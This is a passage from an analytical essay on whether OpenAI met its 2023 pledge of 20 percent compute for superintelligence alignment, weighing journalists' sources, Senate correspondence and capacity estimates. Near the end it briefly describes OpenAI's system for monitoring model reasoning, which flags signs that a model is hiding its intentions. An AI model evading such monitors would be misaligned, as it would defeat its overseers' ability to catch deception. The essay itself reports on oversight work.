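The wrong date is a reason to treat the background in Kahn's article with some care, but less of a reason to doubt its reporting on the compute. The date was public, and Kahn could have checked it against his own magazine. The claims about budgets and refusals came from interviews with people who had no part in the error.

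### Why the sources stayed anonymous

Kahn's sources told him they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned) or both. OpenAI had given them grounds for both fears. In April, five weeks earlier, it had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. Both had co-written the Superalignment team's December paper.

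The threat to equity came from OpenAI's exit paperwork, which Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed on 17 May. Mowshowitz quotes her explanation. OpenAI paid its employees partly in "profit participation units", which resemble shares, and many people got more of their pay in units than in salary. The papers they signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their units. Few people gave this requirement much thought, because a general release is normally a waiver of legal claims.

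When they left, they found that the release also included a non-disparagement agreement that forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, even on the basis of public information. Piper's example of a violation was a former employee telling a friend that the company's latest research paper was poor. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Signing didn't entirely remove the risk, because people could sell their units only at events that OpenAI hosted, and the company could exclude them.

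Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April, refused to sign and gave up equity that was 85 percent of his family's net worth. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee who did sign recalls assuming that OpenAI couldn't really mean to sue people for saying reasonable things, and later got legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable. But someone with most of their savings in OpenAI might not want to test this in court.

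These rules help explain why the story took ten months to come out. Because of them, there would have been silence whether or not OpenAI kept its promise to the team, so the lack of complaints is not evidence that it did, though at most companies it would be weak evidence. William Saunders, a team member who resigned in February 2024, answered "no comment" when people asked why he had left. We can infer almost nothing about the team's compute from that answer.

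Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't find out how senior they were, when they left or what they held against the company. They were close to a team that OpenAI had just broken up, and some may have been loyal to Sutskever in his conflict with Altman, so they had reasons to describe the team's treatment in the worst light. But they also stood to lose a great deal if OpenAI identified them, and they couldn't win public credit without being named. A grudge could easily make someone exaggerate how unfair the refusals were, but it is less likely to make about six people invent a pattern of refusals and attribute it to a named vice president.

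By the time Kahn's article appeared, Altman had written on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision. This may not have reassured a nervous employee. The next day Vox obtained documents which, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, suggested that Altman and other senior executives had approved the terms.

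Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes a message that OpenAI sent to former employees on Thursday 23 May, saying that the company "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". OpenAI also released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements, except where those agreements were mutual. Most former members of the Superalignment team could then complain about the team's compute under their own names without risking their equity, but those still at OpenAI might risk their jobs by doing so.

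## Checking the finding against later accounts

Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team got nowhere near 20 percent, but his Fortune article didn't include the actual amount. A figure appeared almost two years later, in April 2026, in a long New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which is mostly about whether people can trust Altman. Its short passage on the Superalignment team, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, contains the most important new evidence since Kahn's article.

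### A figure for the team's share

Four people who had worked on the team, or closely with it, told Farrow and Marantz that it received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. Kahn's wording was vague enough to fit a share of 8 or 10 percent, which would have broken the promise but still been a large research budget. With a share of only 1 or 2 percent, a modest mistake about OpenAI's total compute could not explain the shortfall.

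The description "on or closely with" could include people outside the team. That could make the figure more reliable, since someone who helped plan budgets elsewhere in the company might know the total more accurately than a researcher would. But the source could also be a sympathetic colleague repeating what team members had said informally.

Neither the passage Mowshowitz quotes nor Tech Brew's summary of the investigation defines "the company's compute". The four people may have meant the July 2023 total from the pledge, the chips running at the time, or everything OpenAI had by the spring of 2024. If OpenAI's compute had doubled by then, 2 percent of the new total would be 4 percent of the old one.

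The figure also has no date. It could be an average over the team's ten months or its share at a particularly bad moment, and most of Kahn's sources said that access got worse after November 2023. It also isn't clear whether all four people gave the same range or whether the range combines different answers, such as 1 percent from one person and 2 percent from another. The number is therefore better as a rough guide to the share (a few percent, not 10 or 15) than as a measurement.

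Tech Brew shortened this to a statement that the team "only got around 1%–2% (on the oldest hardware)", without mentioning the four people. It also described the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, without saying as of what date. Readers would naturally assume that the 20 percent and the 1 to 2 percent were shares of the same total, which nobody has established.

Farrow and Marantz also describe the pledged compute as "potentially worth more than a billion dollars". Since the pledge was for 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the total would be worth more than five billion dollars. They don't explain their estimate in the quoted passage.

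### The oldest chips

Kahn had written only about how much compute the team received. A researcher from the team told Farrow and Marantz that its quality was also poor, with most of it "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". A cluster is a large group of GPUs connected so they can share a job. This is one person's account, but researchers generally know which cluster their experiments run on, so this one is unlikely to have been mistaken.

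Old chips make the percentage harder to interpret because they do less work per hour. Suppose a company has 5,000 old GPUs and 5,000 new ones, and each new one is three times as fast. A team with 200 of the old GPUs has 2 percent of the chips but only 1 percent of the computing power. If the New Yorker's four sources were counting chips, the team's share of computing power was lower than they said, but if they had already allowed for the speed of the chips, their figure needs no further adjustment.

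The team's researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. They could see which chips they got, but were in a weaker position to know why. A fairly innocent possibility is that training the largest models requires the newest chips, while smaller experiments can manage without them. But at a company that sells its models, it is hard to separate training the next one from making money.

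As Farrow and Marantz report it, OpenAI denied only this belief about why the team had worse hardware, not the claims that the team got 1 to 2 percent or that most of its compute was on the oldest cluster.

### What Leike and Murati said

Leike told Farrow and Marantz on the record that the pledge "was a pretty effective retention tool". In the summer of 2023 he had told Filan that the company wanted a number large enough to show it was serious. The two remarks are compatible, since a promise that convinces people that a company is serious will also persuade some of them to stay.

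The later remark does explain what OpenAI stood to gain from the pledge even if it delivered very little compute. Researchers who stayed because of the pledge were giving up other jobs for compute they expected to get. Mowshowitz called the promise "load bearing" and was especially angry that the idea was the company's own. Farrow and Marantz trace the team to meetings in spring 2023, in which Altman stopped talking about endowing a prize and argued for an in-house team instead.

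But Leike may have meant either that OpenAI's leaders made the promise to keep staff or only that it had that effect. He didn't say in that sentence how much compute the team received. He had also joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, soon after resigning, so he was not a disinterested source.

The reported exchange with Murati is potentially more damaging. According to Farrow and Marantz, Leike complained to her about the compute, and she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

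Kahn's sources could describe what the team was getting, but not what the executives thought they owed it. If Murati said this, a senior executive knew about the shortfall and did not expect to make it up. That counts against the most charitable explanation, that OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute in the third and fourth years. An executive with such a plan would presumably have told Leike to wait. The exchange also supports Kahn's report that Murati helped decide on the team's requests, for which he had rather thin evidence.

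The evidence for the exchange is thinner than the evidence for the shortage. The passage has no quotation marks around Murati's words, no date, and no indication of who described the conversation. Leike is the obvious candidate, since he was there and the writers interviewed him, but the source could be someone he told afterwards. "Never been realistic" could mean two things. Murati may have come to that view later, when demand for GPUs turned out to be higher than anyone had planned for, which would be bad planning. Or she may have doubted from the start that OpenAI could spare the compute, which would be considerably worse, because the company would have announced a promise that its own chief technology officer didn't believe.

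### How many people are behind the reports

TechCrunch had one source, Kahn had about six, and The New Yorker had four for its figure. The team had only about 25 members, so some of these sources may have spoken to more than one publication. The counts therefore can't be added together to show that eleven insiders confirmed the story.

If Kahn's six sources and the New Yorker's four were all chosen at random from a team of 25, the chance that none of the four had also spoken to Kahn would be 19/25 × 18/24 × 17/23 × 16/22, or about 31 percent. That leaves roughly a 69 percent chance that at least one person was a source for both articles. But reporters don't find sources at random. Someone willing to discuss a former employer with one journalist is more likely than most to talk to another, which makes overlap more probable. Sources from outside the team would make it less probable, because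 the pool would be larger.

Kahn's six sources could include all the sources for the other two reports, in which case all three reports rely on about six people. Leike and the researcher who complained about the old chips could also be among the New Yorker's four sources. The number of separate sources is probably between six and eleven, and nobody outside the three publications can narrow it down.

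Even with overlapping sources, the second investigation offers some protection against the possibility that Kahn misunderstood his sources or exaggerated what they told him, because Farrow and Marantz were different reporters working for a different magazine. It offers much less protection against a mistake that the whole team shared. If everyone on the team had learned OpenAI's total from the same manager, and the manager was wrong, interviewing them again in 2026 would produce the same error.

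Even if the same person spoke to both magazines, the later account would still add something, because it gave a figure and the person stuck to the story after OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to former employees' equity. But by 2026 the sources had spent two years reading that OpenAI broke its promise, and people can become more certain of their memories of a budget in that time.

The writers seem to have been careful, which is some evidence that they didn't only want to hurt Altman. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview about the investigation, they said they had talked to more than a hundred people. Farrow added that they spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, counting the final fact-check. They also spent months investigating lurid rumours that rivals were spreading about Altman's private life, and reported finding no evidence for them.

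Marantz said in the same interview that they had found no single conclusive piece of evidence, only a pattern of behaviour across many small episodes. Any one episode should be treated with some caution, because writers documenting a pattern tend to choose examples that fit it. Mowshowitz, who is not an admirer of Altman, thought the article was mostly fair but placed it in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism.

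Some articles that repeat the story overstate the evidence. For example, The Blaze relied on TechCrunch for *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe* and wrote that the promised 20 percent "never manifested", although TechCrunch's source had described only refused requests.

### People who have spoken in public

Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the two researchers OpenAI fired in April 2024, is the most useful named witness after Leike. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had decided to go in a somewhat different direction after the events of November, and that it had broken the 20 percent commitment, which had been an important part of recruiting many people. His account fits Leike's later remark about retention.

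Aschenbrenner had been at OpenAI for about a year, according to Fortune (2025), so he saw most of the team's short life. He also had an obvious grievance, because OpenAI had fired him. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports his claim that the company told him his complaint to the board about its security was one reason. OpenAI also accused him of sharing a document that contained sensitive information, and he denied that the information was sensitive. He may still be right about the compute, but he is not a neutral witness, and he could also have been one of Kahn's anonymous sources. His interview supports the general finding but does little to support the figure of 1 to 2 percent.

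The introductory chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), as Big Think describes it, attributes Altman's dismissal to a split among OpenAI's leaders. Altman's side thought that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), and the other side feared that private capital would get in the way of making AGI benefit humanity. A split like this might explain why a safety team would lose arguments over GPUs, but it isn't evidence of how many GPUs the team had.

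After the New Yorker article came out, a current OpenAI researcher who posts as roon gave a more favourable account, though of a later period. Roon wrote that the company's alignment team still exists and is among its "largest and most compute rich research programs". Asked whether this included work on existential safety, roon said it did, to the same extent as the original team's work, and gave detecting deceptive behaviour as an example. Mowshowitz, who quotes the exchange, thinks most of this work is about improving present and near-future models and doubts that it will lead to a way of controlling superintelligence.

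Roon's post doesn't contradict the people who say that the Superalignment team was short of compute in 2023 and 2024. It matters because, if the pledge was to the problem of alignment rather than to that team, compute given to an alignment team in 2026 could count towards it. But "compute rich" is even vaguer than "anything close to", and roon, who belongs to the 2026 team, gave no number.

### The Musk trial

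In the spring of 2026, a federal court in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk, who co-founded the company, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. Altman, Murati and Sutskever testified under oath, and lawyers could challenge their answers and produce company records. Any of the three could have helped settle the question of the promised computing power.

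No testimony on the 20 percent figure has surfaced. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", and that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. The article doesn't mention the Superalignment team or its compute. In an earlier deposition for the same case in October 2025, Sutskever gave "a big new vision" as his reason for leaving OpenAI, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*.

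Murati would have been the most valuable witness, because she could have confirmed or denied the remark to Leike. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she testified by video that Altman had undermined her and was not always truthful. That testimony shows her opinion of Altman but not what she told Leike. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used testimony from her and others to attack Altman's credibility, again without mentioning the pledge. This testimony might reasonably make a jury trust Altman less, but it can't replace a record of who used which GPUs.

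Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gave testimony closer to the subject. She described the closure of her own team and of the Superalignment team, and said it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission "without that kind of work being done". On cross-examination she agreed that commercial AI products needed a lot of compute, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer was about the company in general, and it is somewhat at odds with Leike's plan, which needed a great deal of compute for safety research. According to the Mendocino Voice (2026), which reported her testimony, she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team. The company had confirmed this in May of that year, so either Campbell or the reporter probably confused the two closures.

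The lawyers may have had little reason to ask about the 20 percent. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had warned them, SecurityWeek reported, that "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Musk sued over OpenAI's charitable mission and not the compute pledge, so his defeat doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the pledge.

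## Reading OpenAI's answers

OpenAI has answered the accusation about the Superalignment team's compute only a few times, mostly in the summer of 2024. Its answers are easy to misread because each addresses only part of the accusation and some reword the pledge.

### May 2024

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered first. They posted a joint statement on X on 18 May, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), the day after Leike published his criticisms. They thanked him and said they wanted to explain their overall strategy "in light of the questions his departure has raised".

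Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces the whole statement. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had made the world more aware of what AGI might bring and had been laying the foundations for releasing powerful systems safely. They expected this work to get harder. They also said they were willing to delay releasing a model that didn't meet the company's safety standard, which loosely answered Leike's complaint about "shiny products".

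Altman and Brockman didn't respond to Leike's complaint about compute, and they never mentioned the 20 percent, GPUs or the Superalignment team. They did refer to scalable oversight, one of the team's main subjects, as a hard, unsolved problem. Readers could take this as a sign that the research would continue, but Altman and Brockman didn't say who would do it or with how many chips.

Mowshowitz thought the statement "seemed to say exactly nothing new". That is a little harsh, because, as Kahn pointed out, Altman and Brockman put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make future ones safe. OpenAI had promised the compute for systems that didn't exist yet, and a company that expects to learn most from its current models has less reason to reserve GPUs for that purpose. But Altman and Brockman didn't draw this conclusion, and they promised to keep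 doing safety research on "different timescales".

Their statement came three days before Fortune's report, so it can't be an answer to Kahn's sources. When Kahn asked OpenAI, McGrew and Murati about the accusation, none of them responded.

This silence is weak evidence against OpenAI. Executives at large companies usually leave reporters' questions to the press office, so we can infer almost nothing from McGrew's and Murati's silence. The company's own silence is slightly more informative, because OpenAI did respond to some of the other damaging stories about it that week. It denied having copied Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT and said it had paid another actress, and Altman apologised for the terms in the exit agreements. OpenAI may have had no good answer about the compute, or it may have thought that far fewer people cared about GPU budgets than about Johansson's voice. Kahn also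 doesn't say how long he gave the company to reply.

### What the senators asked

The accusation reached Congress two months later. On 22 July 2024 Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, and Senators Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King sent Altman twelve questions. The first question in the U.S. Senate letter (2024) was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to "dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, the senators wanted to know what steps it had taken or would take, and if not, what percentage safety research was getting.

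They cited both OpenAI's announcement and Kahn's article in a footnote. Whoever drafted the company's answer therefore had the accusation in front of them.

But the senators' question reworded OpenAI's promise. It left out "secured to date", which made the promise larger, and replaced superintelligence alignment with "research on AI safety", which made it easier to keep. It also left out the four-year period. OpenAI could therefore answer about a commitment slightly different from the one it had made.

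The senators also asked for a number only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes without giving one. A question about how much compute OpenAI had used for superintelligence alignment since July 2023, and what share this was of the compute it had secured by that month, would have been harder to avoid. Even so, OpenAI was free to answer as briefly as it liked, because a letter from five senators isn't a subpoena.

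OpenAI first responded on X. DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI's safety and governance after whistleblower claims* (2024) quotes the company on its Preparedness Framework (its rules for assessing dangerous capabilities) and its whistleblower policy, but not on compute. OpenAI replied formally on 31 July, about two weeks before the senators' deadline.

### What Kwon and Altman answered

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote the reply. On the first question, he said that the company had promised the previous July to give AI safety "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" over "a multi-year period". He added that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not only to one team. He wrote that OpenAI was continuing to uphold the commitment.

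The next day, Altman posted a shorter version on X, which NDTV reproduces. "As we said last july", he wrote, OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts "across the entire company".

| Statement | Recipient | Qualifying work | Base | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | The Superalignment team and "many teams" | Superintelligence alignment | Compute "secured to date" | Four years |
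| Senators, 22 July 2024 | Not stated | Research on AI safety | OpenAI's computing resources | Not stated |
| Kwon, 31 July 2024 | Teams across the company | AI safety | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | "Multi-year" |
| Altman, 1 August 2024 | Teams across the company | Safety efforts | "The computing resources" | Not stated |

Kwon was more accurate than the senators about what the 20 percent was a share of. He wrote "had secured", which kept the promise to a fixed amount of compute, but a reader who didn't know the original wording could easily miss this.

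Altman left those words out. Taken literally, his post means a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, which would be a much bigger promise once the company had bought more chips. A critic who wants to hold OpenAI to that larger amount has a better case from this post than from the 2023 announcement. But Altman presented it as a reminder of what the company had already said, so he probably shortened the promise carelessly, as many journalists had.

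Both men added "at least" to OpenAI's original promise of 20 percent. The stronger wording doesn't make the promise harder to keep if more kinds of work count towards it. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* then reported that OpenAI would allocate "up to 20%". This turns the minimum into a maximum, so OpenAI could keep the promise without allocating any computing power.

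The change to the period is less conspicuous. The original four years began in July 2023, so people can check in mid-2027 whether OpenAI has delivered. Kwon instead wrote "multi-year," which sets no end date. He may only have been writing loosely, and his letter didn't cancel the original deadline, but anyone who knew the pledge only from the letter couldn't tell when it was due.

The senators had asked what steps OpenAI was taking, but Kwon's answer on the 20 percent included no steps, no schedule and no figure for the compute spent so far. He was more specific on other subjects. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024), a reprinted Washington Post story, reports that the company told the senators it had consulted more than 100 outside experts about the risks of GPT-4 Omni, its newest model.

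Kwon didn't dispute the facts in Kahn's article. In his answer on compute, he didn't claim that the Superalignment team had received a large share or that executives had approved its requests for GPUs. His answer could be true even if the team got 1 or 2 percent.

His assurance that OpenAI was upholding the commitment is also hard to test. The promise had no yearly schedule, so the company could truthfully say this in July 2024 even if it had used very little of the computing power. NDTV's article repeated the assurance accurately but didn't mention that OpenAI had worded the promise differently in 2023.

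On 8 August, Elizabeth Warren's office published a further U.S. Senate letter (2024) to Altman, which followed up on several points in Kwon's reply. The letter asked how many reports a new staff hotline had received and requested copies of the messages releasing employees from their non-disparagement terms. The answers might have made it easier for witnesses to talk about compute, but neither request was for a compute figure.

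### The company-wide reading

Kwon and Altman interpreted the pledge as covering any safety work at OpenAI, including work on products customers already used. This company-wide reading differs from the problem reading, under which any team can use the compute, but only for superintelligence alignment.

Suppose OpenAI runs a small model over every ChatGPT conversation to catch people who want help making a weapon. This is worthwhile safety work, and it takes more GPU-hours as ChatGPT gains users. All of those hours would count under the company-wide reading, but under the problem reading they would count only if the monitoring was also a way of developing methods for controlling much smarter systems.

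OpenAI would have good commercial reasons to run such a monitor even if it had never made the pledge. If monitoring counts toward the pledge, the company could move closer to 20 percent simply by gaining customers.

Kwon was right to correct Kahn's description of the pledge as a promise to the Superalignment team. The longer version of the pledge and Leike's 2023 interviews both show that OpenAI had never reserved the compute for one team.

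Neither piece of evidence supports counting all safety work toward the 20 percent. OpenAI had described its other safety work separately in the announcement. A study of whether students rely too heavily on ChatGPT, for example, could be valuable without helping anyone control a superintelligence.

The breakup of the Superalignment team is a better argument for Kwon's wording, but it would justify only a statement about the future, and his claim that the commitment had "always" been like this is also about 2023. By July 2024 the team no longer existed, and OpenAI said it was redistributing the team's work across the company. "Safety efforts happening across our company" could therefore fairly describe where superintelligence research was then taking place.

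Kwon could also have argued, though he didn't in his answer on the pledge, that aligning today's models can't be clearly separated from aligning superintelligence. Leike himself had wanted to try his team's methods on GPT-5. Altman and Brockman thought safety research should stay close to the models under development, and someone who agrees might expect to solve the larger problem by making each new model safe in turn. On that view, much ordinary alignment research would count toward the pledge. I doubt that even a generous version of this argument could cover work on bias or spam.

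The senators had widened the purpose first, so Kwon may have been answering in their terms. But they had asked about "research", and he and Altman both wrote about safety "efforts", a broader term that includes work that usually isn't research, such as running a filter on a finished product.

People such as Scott Alexander gave OpenAI credit for the promise it published, and researchers took jobs partly because of it. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI's leaders had all safety work in mind in 2023 and described it badly, but an intention they kept to themselves for a year is a poor reason to read the promise differently.

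### Whether OpenAI was gaslighting

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety commitments, wrote a few days after Kwon's reply that OpenAI was denying it had ever committed compute to Superalignment. He called this "straightforward gaslighting". He quoted the announcement's summary, which mentions the new team and the compute side by side, and said that as far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for Superalignment. He admitted that he hadn't found a really explicit statement from the company's leaders saying so.

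Leike had suggested otherwise on a popular podcast a year earlier. Stein-Perlman's mistake shows that the short version of the pledge had replaced the longer one even among people who followed the subject closely.

He later added a clarification that quoted the longer version and said the compute was promised for superintelligence alignment, not for the Superalignment team. He contrasted superintelligence alignment with the work of OpenAI's preparedness, near-term safety and post-training teams (the post-training team turns a newly trained model into a usable assistant). So he accepted Kwon's point about the recipient but still rejected the company-wide reading.

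The correction made his criticism stronger. The criticism had depended on a promise to the team that OpenAI could show it hadn't made, but it now depends on the purpose stated in the announcement, which Kwon had changed.

Stein-Perlman also maintained that OpenAI had broken the spirit of the commitment by giving the team neither the compute nor a plan for when it would come, even if the literal wording let the company wait until 2027. This argument has a fairly solid basis, although critics can read almost anything into the spirit of a promise. OpenAI had called the team its chief research bet and used the pledge to attract researchers, who can't plan experiments around GPUs that might arrive in three years. One of Kahn's sources had complained about this uncertainty.

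He also wrote that the team's shortage of compute wasn't due to other safety work needing it. He may well be right, but he gave no evidence. Kwon didn't claim that other safety teams had used the missing share, and he didn't name any that had received a large share.

Stein-Perlman also wrote that most people confused a fifth of the compute secured by July 2023 with a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, and that the company was partly to blame for not correcting them. He called Kwon's sentence "close to the maximally misleading way" to describe the limited promise. This seems unfair to Kwon, who had kept the limit when the senators dropped it. But OpenAI benefited from the confusion, which Altman's post added to, and could have cleared it up in one plain sentence.

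"Gaslighting" normally means trying to make people doubt their own memory or judgment. Kwon was right to correct anyone who remembered a promise to a single team. But the promise was about superintelligence, as others remembered, and Kwon told them that OpenAI had always meant something broader. He may have done this deliberately, or he may have chosen a broad phrase without rereading the announcement. Nobody outside the company knows which, so it is safer to call the statement partly inaccurate than gaslighting.

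### Statements since 2024

No OpenAI statement from 2025 or 2026 explaining what happened to the pledge has surfaced, and neither has a company figure from any year for the compute used to fulfill it. When The New Yorker published its investigation in 2026, OpenAI disputed the team's explanation for its old hardware, but the magazine reported no alternative figure from the company.

OpenAI has published other numbers about safety and compute, including one that is easy to mistake for an answer about the Superalignment promise. In August 2026 it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was monitoring its most capable models more closely. Part of the new system reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts and raises an alert if something looks suspicious. The company said the monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent "of the inference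 compute being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). Inference means running a model after it has been trained.

This 20 percent is a share of the compute being monitored, while the promise to the Superalignment team was for 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power. If OpenAI used 100,000 GPU-hours in a day and monitored 10,000 of them, the monitoring would take about 2,000 more, or around 2 percent of the day's total. If it monitored 50,000, the monitoring would take about 10,000 more, or around 9 percent. The Next Web notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its compute it was monitoring, so outsiders can't calculate the actual percentage.

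The monitoring would clearly count as safety work under the company-wide reading. Some of it might also count under the problem reading, since looking for signs that a model is hiding its intentions is close to what the Superalignment team wanted to do. To quantify that part, OpenAI would have to separate it from routine security.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The company wrote that it invests "heavily" in its own alignment and safety research, but did not say how much compute this takes. It also argued that responsible development needs safety work that is "tightly integrated with model building and deployment". This may be sensible, but it makes the compute harder to count, because if one training run makes a model both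 more capable and better behaved, somebody has to decide how much of the run was for safety.

Automating research creates a related difficulty, because when one system works on both alignment and other research, its total compute doesn't show how much went into alignment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had built an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, for work on both "deep learning and alignment". The Superalignment team had wanted one specifically for alignment.

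OpenAI can measure how its researchers use computing power. Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI presented these measurements as an exercise in transparency and said that publishing them should eventually be compulsory. Because they cover research of all kinds, they can't show whether OpenAI kept its promise to the Superalignment team.

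Anthropic, the rival that Leike joined, has published a number closer to what the senators wanted. It estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This is the company's own estimate for a single week, and it is a share of research compute rather than of all the company's compute. Comparing it with OpenAI's 20 percent doesn't show which company cares more about safety.

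Anthropic's estimate weakens one possible excuse for OpenAI's silence, that disclosure would tell competitors how many GPUs it has. A company can publish a percentage without revealing the total. OpenAI could do this for the compute it had secured by July 2023, provided it also explained which work it was counting.

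## Calculating whether the reported share breaks the promise

OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20 percent of its July 2023 compute, while The New Yorker's reported 1 to 2 percent is a share of an undefined total. The percentages alone therefore don't establish that the team received at most a tenth of what it was promised. Comparing them requires converting both to amounts of hardware, and the result depends on how fast OpenAI was growing and how much of the promised compute it owed in the first year.

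### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the chips OpenAI had running provided 100 units of compute in July 2023 and 300 by spring 2024. A team with 1 to 2 percent of the 300 would have had 3 to 6 units, or 3 to 6 percent of the July 2023 total.

One of Kahn's sources listed three schedules that the team thought OpenAI might have meant. At "20% each year for four years", the team needed 20 units from the start. At 5 percent a year, it needed 5. If OpenAI meant 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth, the team needed 1 or 2 units at first and 14 to 17 in the final year.

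The team's 3 to 6 units are far too few for the first schedule and more than enough for the start of the third. The second schedule requires 5 units, so the team may or may not have had enough.

Some of these results depend on the assumptions. Leike counted chips on order as secured, so the base may have been larger than the number of chips running, say 200 units. Or OpenAI's computing power may not have grown at all by spring 2024, in which case the team had only 1 or 2 units.

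| July 2023 base and 2024 fleet | Team had | 20 percent each year | 5 percent a year | 1 or 2 percent at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 100, fleet 300 | 3 to 6 | Needs 20: fails | Needs 5: unclear | Needs 1 or 2: passes |
| Base 200 with orders, fleet 300 | 3 to 6 | Needs 40: fails | Needs 10: fails | Passes at 2, unclear at 4 |
| Base 100, fleet still 100 | 1 to 2 | Needs 20: fails | Needs 5: fails | Passes at 1, unclear at 2 |

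The first schedule fails in every row by a wide margin. OpenAI's fleet would have had to grow tenfold in ten months for 2 percent of the 2024 fleet to equal 20 units.

The 5 percent schedule is also more lenient than it looks. A fleet of 100 units running for four years provides 400 unit-years of compute. A fifth of that is 80 unit-years, or 20 units running the whole time. Five units running the whole time provide only 20 unit-years, a fifth of what the fleet provides in one year. So using 5 percent of the fleet each year adds up to the promised 20 percent only if "the compute we've secured" meant a single year's supply. If it meant four years' supply, using 5 percent of it each year takes 20 units, as in the first schedule. OpenAI never named a unit of measurement, so the lenient reading is possible, but it gives alignment a quarter as much compute.

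### The same calculation with OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has since published its real capacity, though not for the months that matter most here. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company had 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, treats these as year-end figures. Gigawatts only roughly indicate computing power because they measure electricity, and newer chips do more work per watt.

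The 200 megawatts (0.2 gigawatts) of capacity at the end of 2023 can stand in for the July 2023 base, because chips on order in July would have arrived over the following months. Some may have arrived after December, though, and OpenAI may have ordered some of the chips it had in December after the announcement. If capacity then grew at a steady rate through 2024, it reached about 300 megawatts by mid-May.

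These figures happen to match the second row of the table, with megawatts in place of units. The team's 1 to 2 percent comes to 3 to 6 megawatts, which is short of both the 40 required by the first schedule and the 10 required by the second. OpenAI seems to have rounded its figures to the nearest 100 megawatts, but even if the 200 was really 150, the second schedule would require 7.5 megawatts, still above the team's 3 to 6.

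Epoch AI has also converted the capacity into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If capacity grew at a steady rate between the first two dates, OpenAI had about 170,000 in mid-May 2024. The team would then have had the equivalent of 1,700 to 3,400 H100s, while the first schedule required 20,600 and the second about 5,150. Epoch AI's alternative method, based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, gives 506,000 for the end of 2024. Using that figure raises the top of the team's range to only about 3,800.

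The least certain number in this calculation is the base, meaning everything OpenAI had secured by July 2023, including orders. Extending the 2024 growth rate backwards suggests that OpenAI had roughly 54,000 H100-equivalents running that month. The team might have had 5 percent of those, or 2,700, which could have met the second schedule only if the base was less than about 68,000. Leike's remarks about the size of the total and the orders in it make a larger base more likely, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

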